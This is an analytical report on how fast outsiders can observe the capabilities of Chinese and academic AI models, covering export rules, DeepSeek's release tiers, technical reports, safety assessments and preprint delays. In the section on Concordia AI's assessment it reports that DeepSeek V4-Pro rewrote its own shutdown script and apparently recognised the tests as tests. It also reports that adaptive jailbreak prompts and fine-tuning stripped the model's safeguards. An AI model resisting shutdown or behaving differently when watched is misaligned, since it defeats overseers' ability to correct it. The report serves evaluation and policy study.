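Since August 2023, a company that wants to offer the public in mainland China a generative AI service that could influence public opinion has had to undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm. This process caused a long delay when the rules were new. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023, but most people couldn't use it until 31 August, 168 days later, when Baidu opened it to the general public after receiving approval.

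These rules apply to services for people in China. Weights on an international repository aren't such a service, so in principle a company could post them while its Chinese app was still waiting for approval. Registration is therefore more likely to delay hosted access in China than the release of weights.

It can still delay the release of the weights indirectly. Webster notes that Chinese models come out with a degree of political discipline built into the weights. Training a model to avoid forbidden topics takes time after pretraining, which lengthens the lag between the end of pretraining and release.

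### The export-control proposal of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology published a proposal directly relevant to model weights. It would add 40 technologies to the catalogue of exports that China bans or restricts (Announcement No. 48, 商务部, 2026). Of these, 23 concern AI, including large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The public could comment until 15 November.

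The announcement does not cover technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. Models whose weights are already online are therefore exempt, but a new model may not be, because its weights are not public until the company posts them.

The ministry addressed new releases in a set of questions and answers on the same day. According to 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster's news service, companies that open-source AI technology would get automatic licences, in most cases as soon as they filed. Different ways of offering a model abroad would come under different rules:

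| What the company does | Treatment under the proposal |
|---|---|
| Offers a restricted model abroad through an API, app or website | Outside the export rules |
| Open-sources AI technology | Automatic licence |
| Installs a restricted model on its own cloud abroad | Within the rules, but an automatic licence may be available |
| Installs a restricted model on other servers abroad | Within the rules |
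| Exports technology on the banned list | Forbidden |

So the proposal would add a step before weights are released but not before hosted access. If that step became slow, the time between the two would grow.

The effect on very capable models is less clear. The ministry gave using AI to generate and mutate malicious code as an example of a banned technology, and using AI to find software vulnerabilities as an example of a restricted one. Both examples describe specialised tools, but a strong general-purpose model may be able to do either task. If officials treated such a model as a banned technology, the automatic licence presumably wouldn't help. The ministry says most of the listed technologies have specific technical thresholds, which should limit this risk.

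Other entries on the banned list seem unlike the models that companies usually release with open weights. They include models trained on China's "core data" and high-performance agents mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or central government, according to 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026).

**Temporary registration.** One part of the announcement, a registration requirement, took effect immediately. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, a company must register with the commerce ministry before exporting any technology on the proposed list, including exports already under way. It must register when it transfers ownership of a technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control, or when the ministry specifically asks. The company decides for itself whether the list covers its technology.

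Registration appears to be a notification rather than a request for permission, since the announcement contains no mention of approval. The company must state the recipient, destination country, intended use and expected price. These requirements suit a sale to a known customer better than a free download available worldwide.

The requirement doesn't seem to have held anything up for long. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October, six days after the announcement. Its source was Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, which had an interest in showing that the process was painless. But other releases continued too. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 weights were public by 22 October, and Moonshot released the Kimi K3.1 Pro weights on 4 November,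 19 days after the announcement and before the comment period had ended.

**How restrictive are the rules?** The ministry says that the list is precise and limited, that most AI technology will remain free to export, and that the revision targets no particular country. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke is warier. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026), she writes that Beijing is making clear it can cut off the supply of open models, though it isn't doing so.

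The dates so far support the ministry's account of the short-term effect, a delay of days at most. That is consistent with Thorbecke's point, which is about what the government could do later, once a licensing system is in place. Webster argued in August that Beijing could already stop a company from releasing weights, by legal or other means, so the proposal may add less power than it seems to. But it does give officials a regular occasion to look at a model before its weights leave the country.

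The rules would also affect new technology most, because the ministry says it will remove items from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. A model that trails the leaders would probably get through easily, but officials would be more likely to question a future model at the frontier.

### DeepSeek's release policy

In an undated explanation of how its models work, DeepSeek states that it releases all model weights under the MIT License, which lets people use and modify them freely. But on 3 December 2026, the company published a policy under which it may withhold some weights.

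The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably steer or shut down a model. For each of these areas, DeepSeek compares a candidate model with the strongest open-weight model and with a reference group of frontier models. 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, sets out the three resulting tiers and their conditions:

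| Tier | The model's position in a risk area | What DeepSeek needs before it releases the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | A standard risk assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier group | A red-line analysis, safety measures, tests without external safeguards, consideration of a phased release, and the ethics committee's approval |
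| L3 | Equal to or above the frontier group | A red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin, and the committee's approval |

A red line marks the level of risk that DeepSeek won't accept. The analysis estimates how much risk would remain after safety measures and how far that is from the line. DeepSeek can release the weights of an L3 model only if the remaining risk is below the line by some margin and the company has recorded the reasons internally.

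DeepSeek assesses hosted services and downloadable weights separately, so a model approved for hosting isn't automatically approved for download. 刘 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that a hosted model runs behind filters on DeepSeek's servers, but those filters don't come with the weights, so DeepSeek has to run tests without them on every model it intends to open.

The filters can make a large difference in testing. DeepSeek commissioned *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813系统性风险评估*, an assessment by the Beijing organisation Concordia AI that came out on 25 November. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's safeguards and in 12% with them, so someone who could test only the hosted version would have seen the behaviour much less often.

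**The strongest models may be released last.** Under the policy, DeepSeek can use the standard release route for an ordinary model that trails its open rivals, but a model that catches up with the closed frontier in hacking or biology faces the most demanding conditions. DeepSeek may delay that model's weights or never release them. This makes open weights less useful for early warning, because outsiders would most want to examine such a model.

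This can happen even to a model that looks unremarkable overall, because DeepSeek assigns tiers by risk area rather than by average benchmark score. If a new model trailed the leading closed models in mathematics, writing and general knowledge but matched them in finding security flaws, it would be L3 for cyberattacks. An outsider who saw no weights and only a middling average score could easily conclude that DeepSeek had produced nothing important.

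Even if DeepSeek withheld an L3 model's weights, it could approve the model for its app and API. Outsiders would then know the model existed and could test much of what it did, though filters would limit their tests. But hosting isn't guaranteed either. If DeepSeek judges the remaining risk unacceptable, it can pause the release, substitute another version or remove dangerous capabilities, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). In the last two cases, the public would receive a model on schedule, but it would be weaker than the one DeepSeek had built.

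It is uncertain how strictly DeepSeek will apply the policy, and a lenient ethics committee could approve an L3 model quickly. The thresholds depend on expert judgement rather than fixed numbers, and the company hasn't committed to publishing its full analysis of safety margins. Yicai's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that the committee will have at least seven members from DeepSeek's own teams, including management and product, and may invite outside experts. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* adds that the people who evaluate safety must be organisationally independent of those who manage releases. 刘 doubts that companies will always keep such voluntary commitments when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

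The tiers are also relative, which could make DeepSeek's release dates depend on its competitors. The frontier group consists of leading closed models that outsiders can use through an API. If Western labs keep their best models internal, those models aren't part of the comparison, and a DeepSeek model could reach L3 while still well behind the real frontier. A model's tier can also fall as competitors release better ones. Suppose DeepSeek finishes a model in March that equals the best closed models in cyberattacks, and withholds its weights. By June the closed labs have released something better, so a fresh assessment would put the model in L2. In August a rival releases the weights of an even stronger model, and DeepSeek's model drops to L1. DeepSeek could then release it by the standard route, five months after finishing it, but outsiders would no longer learn much about the frontier from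 it.

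## What do Chinese labs' technical reports and weights reveal, and when?

Leading Chinese labs tend to publish a technical report within days of releasing a model. The reports explain in detail how the model works but disclose little about its training data. Labs have sometimes published evidence about safety months later.

### How soon the reports appear

| Model | Release | Technical report | Time between |
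|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26 December 2024 | December 2024 | At most 5 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | January 2025 | At most 11 days |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | Early 2026 | February 2026 | 6 days |
| DeepSeek V4 (preview) | About 24 April 2026 | June 2026 | At most 67 days |

The upper limits assume that each DeepSeek report came out on the last day of the month in which a preprint server (a site for papers not yet peer reviewed) lists it. The six-day figure for Kimi K2.5 comes from Epoch AI's dates. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), a paper on coding agents, also dates the Kimi K2.5 report to February 2026 in its reference list.

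The actual delay for DeepSeek V4 was probably shorter than 67 days. The report links to the weights and describes the version that DeepSeek released in April, apparently on the 24th, given its version number, 0424. DeepSeek may well have written the report for that launch and posted it somewhere else before June.

That link also shows that the preview was open-weight, so outsiders could download a weaker V4 from the start. They had to wait 105 to 134 days after the preview only for the improved official version, whose weights came out in August.

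### What DeepSeek disclosed about V3 and V4

The larger of the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters (weights). It is a mixture-of-experts model, so much of the network consists of subnetworks called experts, and only a few of them process each token (a word or piece of a word). Each layer has one expert that processes every token and 384 others, of which the model uses six for each token. As a result, only 49 billion parameters are active for any one token.

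The report also gives the number of layers (61), their size, the learning rate and the batch size, and it explains a new attention mechanism. Attention lets a model relate each token to earlier ones, which takes more computation and memory as the text gets longer. V4 compresses what it stores about earlier text. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the cache memory that its predecessor V3.2 needed.

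These details let outsiders estimate compute. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token:

pretraining compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

Liu, Xue and colleagues (2024) described the earlier V3 model in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, and *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of reasoning models, summarises its main figures. The rule gives these estimates for the two models:

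| | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 49 billion |
| Pretraining text | 14.8 trillion tokens | 33 trillion tokens |
| Estimated pretraining compute | 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations | 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations |

V4-Pro's pretraining therefore took about three times as much compute as V3's. The estimates don't include post-training or abandoned runs. Disclosures like these presumably help explain why Epoch AI is more confident in its compute estimate for V4-Pro than in its estimate for GPT-5.

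DeepSeek also disclosed the cost of training V3, which according to the survey was about $5.5 million for 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips. That is roughly $2 per chip-hour, which looks like a rental price, so the total probably leaves out salaries and the purchase of the cluster. The V4 report's account of the training set-up does not include the number of chips, the chip-hours or the cost.

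According to the V4 report, DeepSeek began post-training by training a separate specialist model for each area, such as mathematics, coding or work as an agent. It then trained a single model to imitate all of them, a form of distillation that uses the developer's own models. Some of V4's abilities must therefore have existed inside DeepSeek before the released model was complete. The report doesn't show how long before, because it measures pretraining in tokens and steps rather than calendar dates.

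DeepSeek disclosed some of the problems it had training V4. The model's prediction error repeatedly jumped, and going back to an earlier checkpoint helped only temporarily. DeepSeek describes two remedies and says it doesn't fully understand why they work. This is useful to other developers, but it covers problems in runs that eventually succeeded. Outsiders still don't know how many runs DeepSeek abandoned, and they can't easily tell which of V4's many new components matter. The online commentary *DeepSeek V4* quotes DeepSeek's plan to reduce the architecture to "its most essential designs" in future versions.

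The report is much vaguer about data. It lists mathematics, code, web pages and long documents, and mentions a particular effort to collect scientific papers, but it doesn't give the share of each. DeepSeek filtered out web text that was generated automatically in bulk, but doesn't say how much of the remaining text other companies' models wrote. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026), a developer page for the August version, describes the training text only as more than 10 trillion tokens and lists the method of data collection as "Undisclosed". DeepSeek's report covers the April preview, so it can't explain why the August version was so much better at coding.

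A lab's own scores also need careful reading. DeepSeek found that V4-Pro fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on standard reasoning benchmarks and concluded that it was about 3 to 6 months behind the leading models. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the same preview and put it about 8 months behind. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because CAISI's figure combines benchmarks from several areas, and open models often do worse on private tests. But a reader with only DeepSeek's report would have placed the model two to five months closer to the frontier than CAISI did. Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026) dates CAISI's results to 1 May, only about a week after the preview came out.

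### DeepSeek-R1 and the *Nature* paper

DeepSeek released R1's weights and a preprint in January 2025. It published the training cost and a set of safety tests with a peer-reviewed article in *Nature* on 17 September, 240 days after the weights.

In the article, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe the method closely enough for other researchers to try it. They started from the base model of DeepSeek-V3 and trained it to solve problems whose answers a computer could check. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. The training method then compared each answer's reward with the rewards of the other 15:

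advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the model gets 4 of the 16 right. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, without a human having to write an example solution.

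DeepSeek used this method alone to produce a forerunner called R1-Zero. Its score on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek went through several more stages to produce R1, which scored 79.8% on the AIME. R1-Zero therefore already had almost all of R1's ability on this test, and the later stages mostly improved other things, such as following instructions. DeepSeek released R1-Zero's weights too, so outsiders can test it themselves.

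The *Nature* article points to its supplementary information for R1's training cost. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the supplement puts it at $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model. According to Reuters' *DeepSeek's Hit AI Model Cost Much Less to Train than Reported* (2025), this was the first estimate DeepSeek had released for R1, and the company used 512 H800 chips.

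The $294,000 must cover more than R1's final training run. Particle.news' *Nature Publishes DeepSeek R1 Paper, Detailing $294,000 Training and H800 Cluster* reports that this run took 80 hours. On 512 chips, that is 40,960 chip-hours, or about $82,000 at V3's rate of $2 per chip-hour. The other $212,000 or so presumably paid for earlier stages such as R1-Zero. The usual comparison of the $294,000 with rivals' training costs is misleading if it leaves out the base model, which cost about 20 times as much as turning it into R1.

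The 80-hour figure also suggests that R1's observability lag could have been short. If the final run took so little time, DeepSeek could have finished R1 very shortly before releasing it. The figure doesn't show that it did, and DeepSeek didn't publish it until eight months after the release.

Particle.news reports that the journal's review led DeepSeek to add sections on safety. Guo and colleagues rate R1's own safety as moderate, comparable with that of OpenAI's GPT-4o from May 2024. They rate it as superior when R1 runs with DeepSeek's "risk control system", which doesn't come with a downloaded copy.

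DeepSeek also responded to suspicions that it had trained R1 on the outputs of American models. It said R1's success did not depend on this, Scientific American reports. According to Particle.news, DeepSeek acknowledged that the base model had probably absorbed some AI-generated text from the web. Outsiders can't check either statement without the training data.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed DeepSeek's paper for *Nature*, told Science News (*A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*) that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand" by submitting to peer review. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* objects to the paper's contaminated training data and limited safety evaluations. Both assessments can be right, since a paper may describe its algorithm well while describing its data poorly.

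The two-stage disclosure is easy to misdate. The preprint of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) is still listed under January 2025, but DeepSeek has since expanded the text, which now refers to a table of training costs. A reader who dated everything in the current file by that listing would conclude that DeepSeek disclosed the cost eight months before it did.

### What outsiders can do with weights

A tester who has downloaded a model's weights can repeat a test on the same version years later. DeepSeek replaced the April preview of V4-Pro in August, but anybody who kept a copy of the preview can still run both versions and check how much the model improved. Outsiders can't do this once a closed lab withdraws an old model.

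Outsiders can also train the model further. In July 2026, about two to three months after the V4 preview appeared, *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) described post-training the V4 models on Huawei's Ascend chips, using "full-parameter" training, which can adjust every weight. Some closed labs let customers fine-tune a hosted model, but those labs decide what customers may do and can stop them.

Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that ordinary tests miss. A model might be able to carry out a cyberattack but refuse when a tester asks. A little more training can remove the refusals and show that the model already had the ability. Guo and colleagues warn that fine-tuning a public model in this way could compromise its safety protections, so the same access is useful to both testers and attackers.

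With the weights, researchers can also record which parts of the network are active while the model answers a question, then change those parts and see whether the answer changes. They can check some of the technical report too, because the files show how many layers and parameters the model has. But the files don't show what text DeepSeek trained the model on, how many runs failed or what the training cost, so outsiders still have to rely on what DeepSeek says about these.

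Anyone who runs the weights can test the model without the provider's filters. The main obstacle is hardware. V4-Pro stores most of its parameters in a four-bit format but still takes up at least 800 gigabytes. The eight H100 chips that can run Llama 3.1 405B have a total of 640 gigabytes of memory, so V4-Pro needs a larger machine.

### Concordia AI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro

Concordia AI published its assessment of the official V4-Pro on 25 November 2026, 104 days after the release. Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) describes an 84-page report on 36 evaluations. Of these, 16 measured dangerous capabilities, 13 measured behaviour, and 7 measured how well the model resisted attacks on its safeguards.

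Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which DeepSeek paid for, states that Concordia designed and ran the tests itself, that DeepSeek could not review or veto the findings, and that the payment didn't depend on the results. These are sensible protections, although DeepSeek still chose the assessor.

Concordia found that the model could help people find and exploit security flaws but could not complete an attack on a live target by itself. In biology, it beat baseline scores set by experts or other people on some tests. Its dangerous capabilities were below those of the best closed and open-weight models in all five risk areas, which would put it in the lowest of DeepSeek's new release tiers.

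V4-Pro's safety scores depended heavily on the safeguards around the model. When attackers adapted their prompts to get past its refusals, the scores fell by about 40 to 65 points out of 100. Adding external guardrails raised the scores under attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. With the guardrails on, V4-Pro was at least as safe as the comparable open-weight models that Concordia tested. Testing only the hosted service could therefore badly understate the risk from a copy run without guardrails.

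Concordia's most striking result is that the model sometimes rewrote its own shutdown script. It is also one of the least certain, because Concordia often saw signs that the model recognised the shutdown tests as tests, and a model that knows it is being tested may behave differently in real use.

Concordia ran its tests through an API rather than on a downloaded copy. In principle, an assessor could test a closed model the same way if its developer agreed to switch off the filters. But checking Concordia's results on V4-Pro doesn't require DeepSeek's agreement, because anyone with enough hardware can run the model without guardrails.

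The 104 days are how long one large study took to appear, and outsiders learned from smaller studies much sooner. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) mentions an earlier test in which the US research group FAR.AI found V4-Pro's built-in safeguards brittle. CAISI published results for the April preview in about a week, and government testers took at most 15 days for Kimi K3. Concordia also compared V4-Pro with GLM 5.3, whose weights came out only in October, so Concordia probably did some of its testing in the last two months before publication.

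Stan reports that Tencent had two safety firms, Alice and Fangcun AI, test its Hy4 model before release in November 2026. If other Chinese developers do the same, safety evidence could appear with much less delay.

### Comparison with a closed lab's system card

Closed labs usually publish a system card on release day, with safety results from the developer and often from outside evaluators. DeepSeek's V4 report lists no safety section in its table of contents.

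| Information | Typical closed flagship | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters and amount of training text | Usually undisclosed | In the technical report |
| Broad safety assessment | Release day, in the system card | 104 days after the official version's release |
| Tests without the provider's filters | Only with the developer's help | Possible as soon as the weights are out |
| Repeating a test on the same version | Only while the developer offers it | Possible for as long as someone keeps the files |

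On release day, a system card probably gives better warning of a dangerous capability than the weights do, because the developer has had weeks to test the model and outsiders have only just received the weights. But readers mostly have to trust the card, and outside evaluators may have had only a few days with the model. After several weeks, weights allow stronger conclusions, because independent groups can run tests the developer did not choose.

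A developer could release weights and a detailed system card on the same day. DeepSeek's new policy already requires much of the testing such a card would need, though not full publication.

### The delayed reaction to DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024, but markets and most policymakers paid little attention until late January 2025. US technology shares fell sharply on 27 January, 32 days after V3 came out and a week after R1. This delay was an attention lag, the time between a capability becoming visible and people acting on it. It adds to the observability lag, and a developer can't shorten it simply by publishing sooner.

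Specialists had already noticed V3. In his essay on DeepSeek and export controls, Amodei argued that V3 was the real innovation and should have caught people's attention a month earlier. He said Anthropic had noticed it at the time. The low training cost that alarmed investors was also largely V3's. DeepSeek did not publish a figure for R1 until September, so the $5.5 million in the January headlines had been available since the V3 report.

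Language probably explains little of the delay. DeepSeek wrote both the V3 and R1 reports in English, yet the reaction to R1 took only a week. Language may matter more for other documents, such as regulations and company policies, which often appear in Chinese first. Even there the delay can be short. Concordia's English page about V4-Pro is dated one day after the assessment came out.

DeepSeek's obscurity is a more plausible cause. Few investors or officials had a reason to read a technical report from a company they had never heard of, particularly in the week after Christmas. By the time R1 appeared, V3 had made DeepSeek better known among people who follow AI, and they could explain to others why the new model mattered.

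R1 was also easier to appreciate. People could compare it directly with OpenAI's o1, another reasoning model, and watch it work through a problem before answering. V3 was impressive mainly for how little it had cost. The two releases differed in too many ways to show how much of the faster reaction to R1 came from the model and how much from DeepSeek's growing reputation.

CAISI tested V4 quickly, which suggests that DeepSeek is now too well known to escape scrutiny, but a strong model from a little-known lab could still go unnoticed for weeks. Anyone who dates progress by news coverage will also get the order of events wrong. DeepSeek's V3 came out 25 days before R1, but to most of the world they looked like a single breakthrough in the last week of January.

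## How quickly does academic AI work become visible?

Academic AI research usually becomes public as a preprint, often months before a journal or conference publishes it. Researchers get credit for being first, so they have little reason to delay publishing a finished result. A few groups share their work while a model is still training. Outsiders mostly learn about new methods from these early releases. Universities usually can't afford to train the largest models, so they are rarely the first to show a frontier capability.

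### From experiment to publication

An academic group typically runs its experiments, writes a paper, posts it as a preprint and submits it to a conference or journal. Some groups release their code with the preprint, some wait until the paper is accepted, and others never release it.

Good measurements of the time from the last experiment to the preprint are hard to find, partly because few papers include the dates of their experiments. In *Frontier Lag*, an audit of papers that test language models, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) found that only 18.4% of the papers whose full text they could process stated when the tests took place.

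*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) measured the time from the release of the newest model a study named to the study's publication. The median for preprints was about three months. Outside researchers can't usually test a model before its release, so in about half of these cases the experiments, writing and posting together took roughly three months or less. This gives a rough upper limit on the time taken by posting alone. However, only 36% of the preprints named a model in the title or abstract, and testing an existing model is much quicker than training a new one.

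Peer review takes longer. Gringras and Salahshoor put the typical time from submission to publication at about 180 days. For example, Narayanan, Sekhon and colleagues (2026) submitted *FairSense-AgentiX*, a paper on software for analysing fairness and risk in AI, to the Journal of Open Source Software on 8 May 2026, and the journal published it 175 days later. That journal only reviews software whose code is already public, so people could use the program before the paper was published.

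Preprints let readers avoid the wait for other papers too. *What Have We Learned from OpenReview?* (Wang et al., 2021) examined submissions from 2017 to 2020 to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. It found 1,158 of them on arXiv, the largest preprint server, and 948 of these (82%) had appeared there before the conference announced its decisions. In 2020 the share was 91%. These figures exclude submissions that never went to arXiv.

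Early posting matters most for work that goes to journals. *How many preprints have actually been printed and why* (2023) found that, of the computer science preprints that were formally published, nearly half appeared in journals and about a third at conferences. It suggests that slow journals give authors more reason to post first. *The potential of preprints to accelerate scholarly communication* (2013) found no significant fall over the years in the delay between arXiv posting and journal publication.

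### Academic tests of existing models

Universities also make capabilities visible by testing models that companies have released. These tests often cover models that are no longer close to the frontier.

In medicine, the average time between a model's release and a study of it grew from about four months in early 2023 to about 18 months in spring 2026. The median randomised trial tested a model that was 21 months old. Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute this mainly to the choice of model rather than to slow research, because 62% of the trials tested a model family that its developer no longer updated, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families still in development, trials were no further behind than other work.

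That comparison includes only 22 trials, and it doesn't entirely rule out slow research as a cause. A two-year trial is more likely to outlast the model it tests, so some trials may be in the discontinued group because they were slow.

Gringras and Salahshoor used the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare the best model in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of testing. The median paper was 10.45 points behind, about half the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. But most papers gave no test date, so the calculation assumes that testing took place 180 days before publication. The median gap is 14.84 points if testing took place on the day of publication and 3.83 if it took place a year earlier. Among the 746 papers with usable dates and scores, the median gap was 3.52 points. The typical paper was behind the frontier under every assumption, but it's hard to know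 by how much.

Readers can easily miss this. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general rather than about the models tested. The conclusion in a 2026 paper that AI can't do a certain task may be based on tests of a model from 2024.

### Projects that train in public

Some academic projects publish their work before they have a finished model. Marin, which began at Stanford University, calls itself an open lab and shares its code, data, experiments and mistakes in real time. According to *Stanford's Marin foundation model* (Kilaru and Hall, 2025), it also shares training logs and hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate).

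Every Marin experiment has an "issue", a public discussion page on the code-hosting site GitHub. Under Marin's rules, researchers link the training runs to the issue, comment as they fix bugs or change their minds, and keep a short summary of where the experiment stands. The code goes into a file with the same number as the issue. Marin also keeps its failed experiments in the record, whereas companies' technical reports mostly leave out failures.

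An early list of Marin experiments includes an attempt to reproduce part of the post-training of OLMo 2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Other groups can try this because Ai2 publishes the data, code and intermediate checkpoints of its OLMo models. The checkpoints let researchers study how an ability developed during training, but Ai2 has generally released them with the finished model, so they give little advance notice of that ability.

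When a group publishes during training, the observability lag can be zero or negative. Marin's 32-billion-parameter model is an example. Work on it started in June 2025, according to Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), which was published that December. Suppose the public record opened on 1 June, a checkpoint reached some target score on 1 September, training ended on 31 October and Google's account appeared on 1 December. Of these dates, only the months of the first and last are real.

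| What outsiders see | Date | Lag from end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Plan and start of the run | 1 June | −152 days |
| Checkpoint that reaches the target score | 1 September | −60 days |
| Final entries in the training log | 31 October | 0 days |
| Written account | 1 December | 31 days |

The June lag is negative because outsiders could see only a plan at that point. The September lag is negative only because training continued for another 60 days after the model reached the target ability. That lag is zero if measured from the day the model reached the target.

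The final model can also differ from the public plan. Google says Marin starts with a solid recipe, monitors the run closely and makes changes along the way. An outsider who read the plan in June and didn't check again might have had the wrong idea of what Marin was building.

### Why academic groups show methods first

Marin 32B is small by 2026 standards. Stanford HAI lists Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters, about 88 times as many. The difference in compute per token may be smaller, because K3 may use only some of its parameters for each token, but it is still a very large gap for a university to close.

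Google provided the chips for Marin's earlier 8-billion-parameter model through a research programme. That model, released in May 2025, beat Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, released in July 2024, on 14 of 19 benchmarks. Marin's model could therefore do roughly what a company's small model had been able to do ten months before, but outsiders could now see how Marin had done it.

Staffing is also a problem. Google notes that the 32B run started just as students were graduating or leaving for internships. In Stanford HAI's article, Landay argues that universities should build leading-edge systems themselves, since they can commit to projects that last longer than a product cycle. Until someone funds that work, universities will probably contribute more by developing ideas than by building frontier models.

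Some of these ideas are public long before most people see their importance. In 1991, four researchers at MIT and the University of Toronto published the mixture-of-experts method and tested it on telling vowels apart. DeepSeek used a descendant of it to save computation in V4, 35 years later. The computers of 1991 couldn't run networks large enough for the savings to matter much, and a reader of the paper then would have had little reason to expect today's models.

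Early access to methods is therefore a weak warning. It shows which techniques a company could use, but not which will work at scale or whether a company is already using them.

### The arXiv cap and the flood of papers

On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Boboris (2026) in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect from authors who use AI. Monthly submissions had risen from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 papers led to almost 9,000 support tickets.

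Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small proportion of authors were submitting many low-quality papers and taking up too much of the volunteer moderators' time. As a result, good papers could wait "for days or weeks". These submissions had therefore already delayed some careful researchers' papers before the cap existed.

The cap covers all subjects together, and rejected papers still count towards it (闻乐, 2026). A submitter can also have no more than three papers in process at a time. A researcher who works alone and finishes five papers on 1 October could submit two that day, two on 1 November and the last on 1 December, which adds 61 days to the fifth paper's lag. But the cap applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to all its authors (telescoper, 2026), so members of large teams can take turns submitting.

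The cap didn't reduce total submissions in its first month. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October, 4.4% more than in September. October had an extra day, so the daily rate rose by only about 1%. Most researchers presumably never wrote more than two papers a month, but the cap may still have stopped some of the most excessive submitters.

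Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv now limits how much science enters the record each month to what its moderators have time to handle. Researchers with AI tools can sometimes get from a question to a result in days, and Avasthi considers this real science as long as people choose the questions and judge the answers. The cap of two papers a month would be a poor fit for some of this work. One submitter would need 30 years to post the 722 mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI released in October.

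A larger problem may be that papers go unnoticed even when they are posted promptly. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) surveyed reviewers at ICML 2021, another leading machine learning conference, about preprints they had come across outside the review process. Even these specialists had seen only about 11% of papers from the ten top-ranked institutions and 7% of the rest.

This was well before the recent surge in papers. 闻乐 reports that submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence category have grown more than sixfold since 2024, so someone who skims as many titles as they did then now covers less than a sixth of them. Search tools and AI summaries help, but readers have to know what to ask for. Readers will probably still notice an important paper from a famous laboratory quickly, but one from an unknown group could easily go unnoticed for longer than DeepSeek-V3 did in December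 2024.

Conferences, which used to help readers choose papers, are also struggling. Times Higher Education's *Anger at ‘arbitrary’ conference rejections after submissions soar* (2026) reports that scholars accused leading conferences of unfair rejections after record submissions. ICLR's organisers replied that they had to cull some submissions because of an influx of badly written AI-generated papers. A rejected paper can stay on arXiv, but fewer people may read it without the conference's endorsement.

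### Publication limits at corporate labs

Corporate researchers may have to wait for permission to publish. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its publication rules, citing interviews with seven current and former staff scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The newspaper described a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, as quoted by Slashdot. Some papers never come out, including, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, papers with sensitive information about the company's Gemini models or comparisons that made Gemini look bad.

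A six-month embargo lasts about as long as a typical peer review, but outsiders can read an academic preprint during review, whereas they can't read an embargoed paper until the embargo ends. The embargoed paper may then face peer review as well. The second restriction also biases the published record in Gemini's favour, and that bias will not disappear with time.

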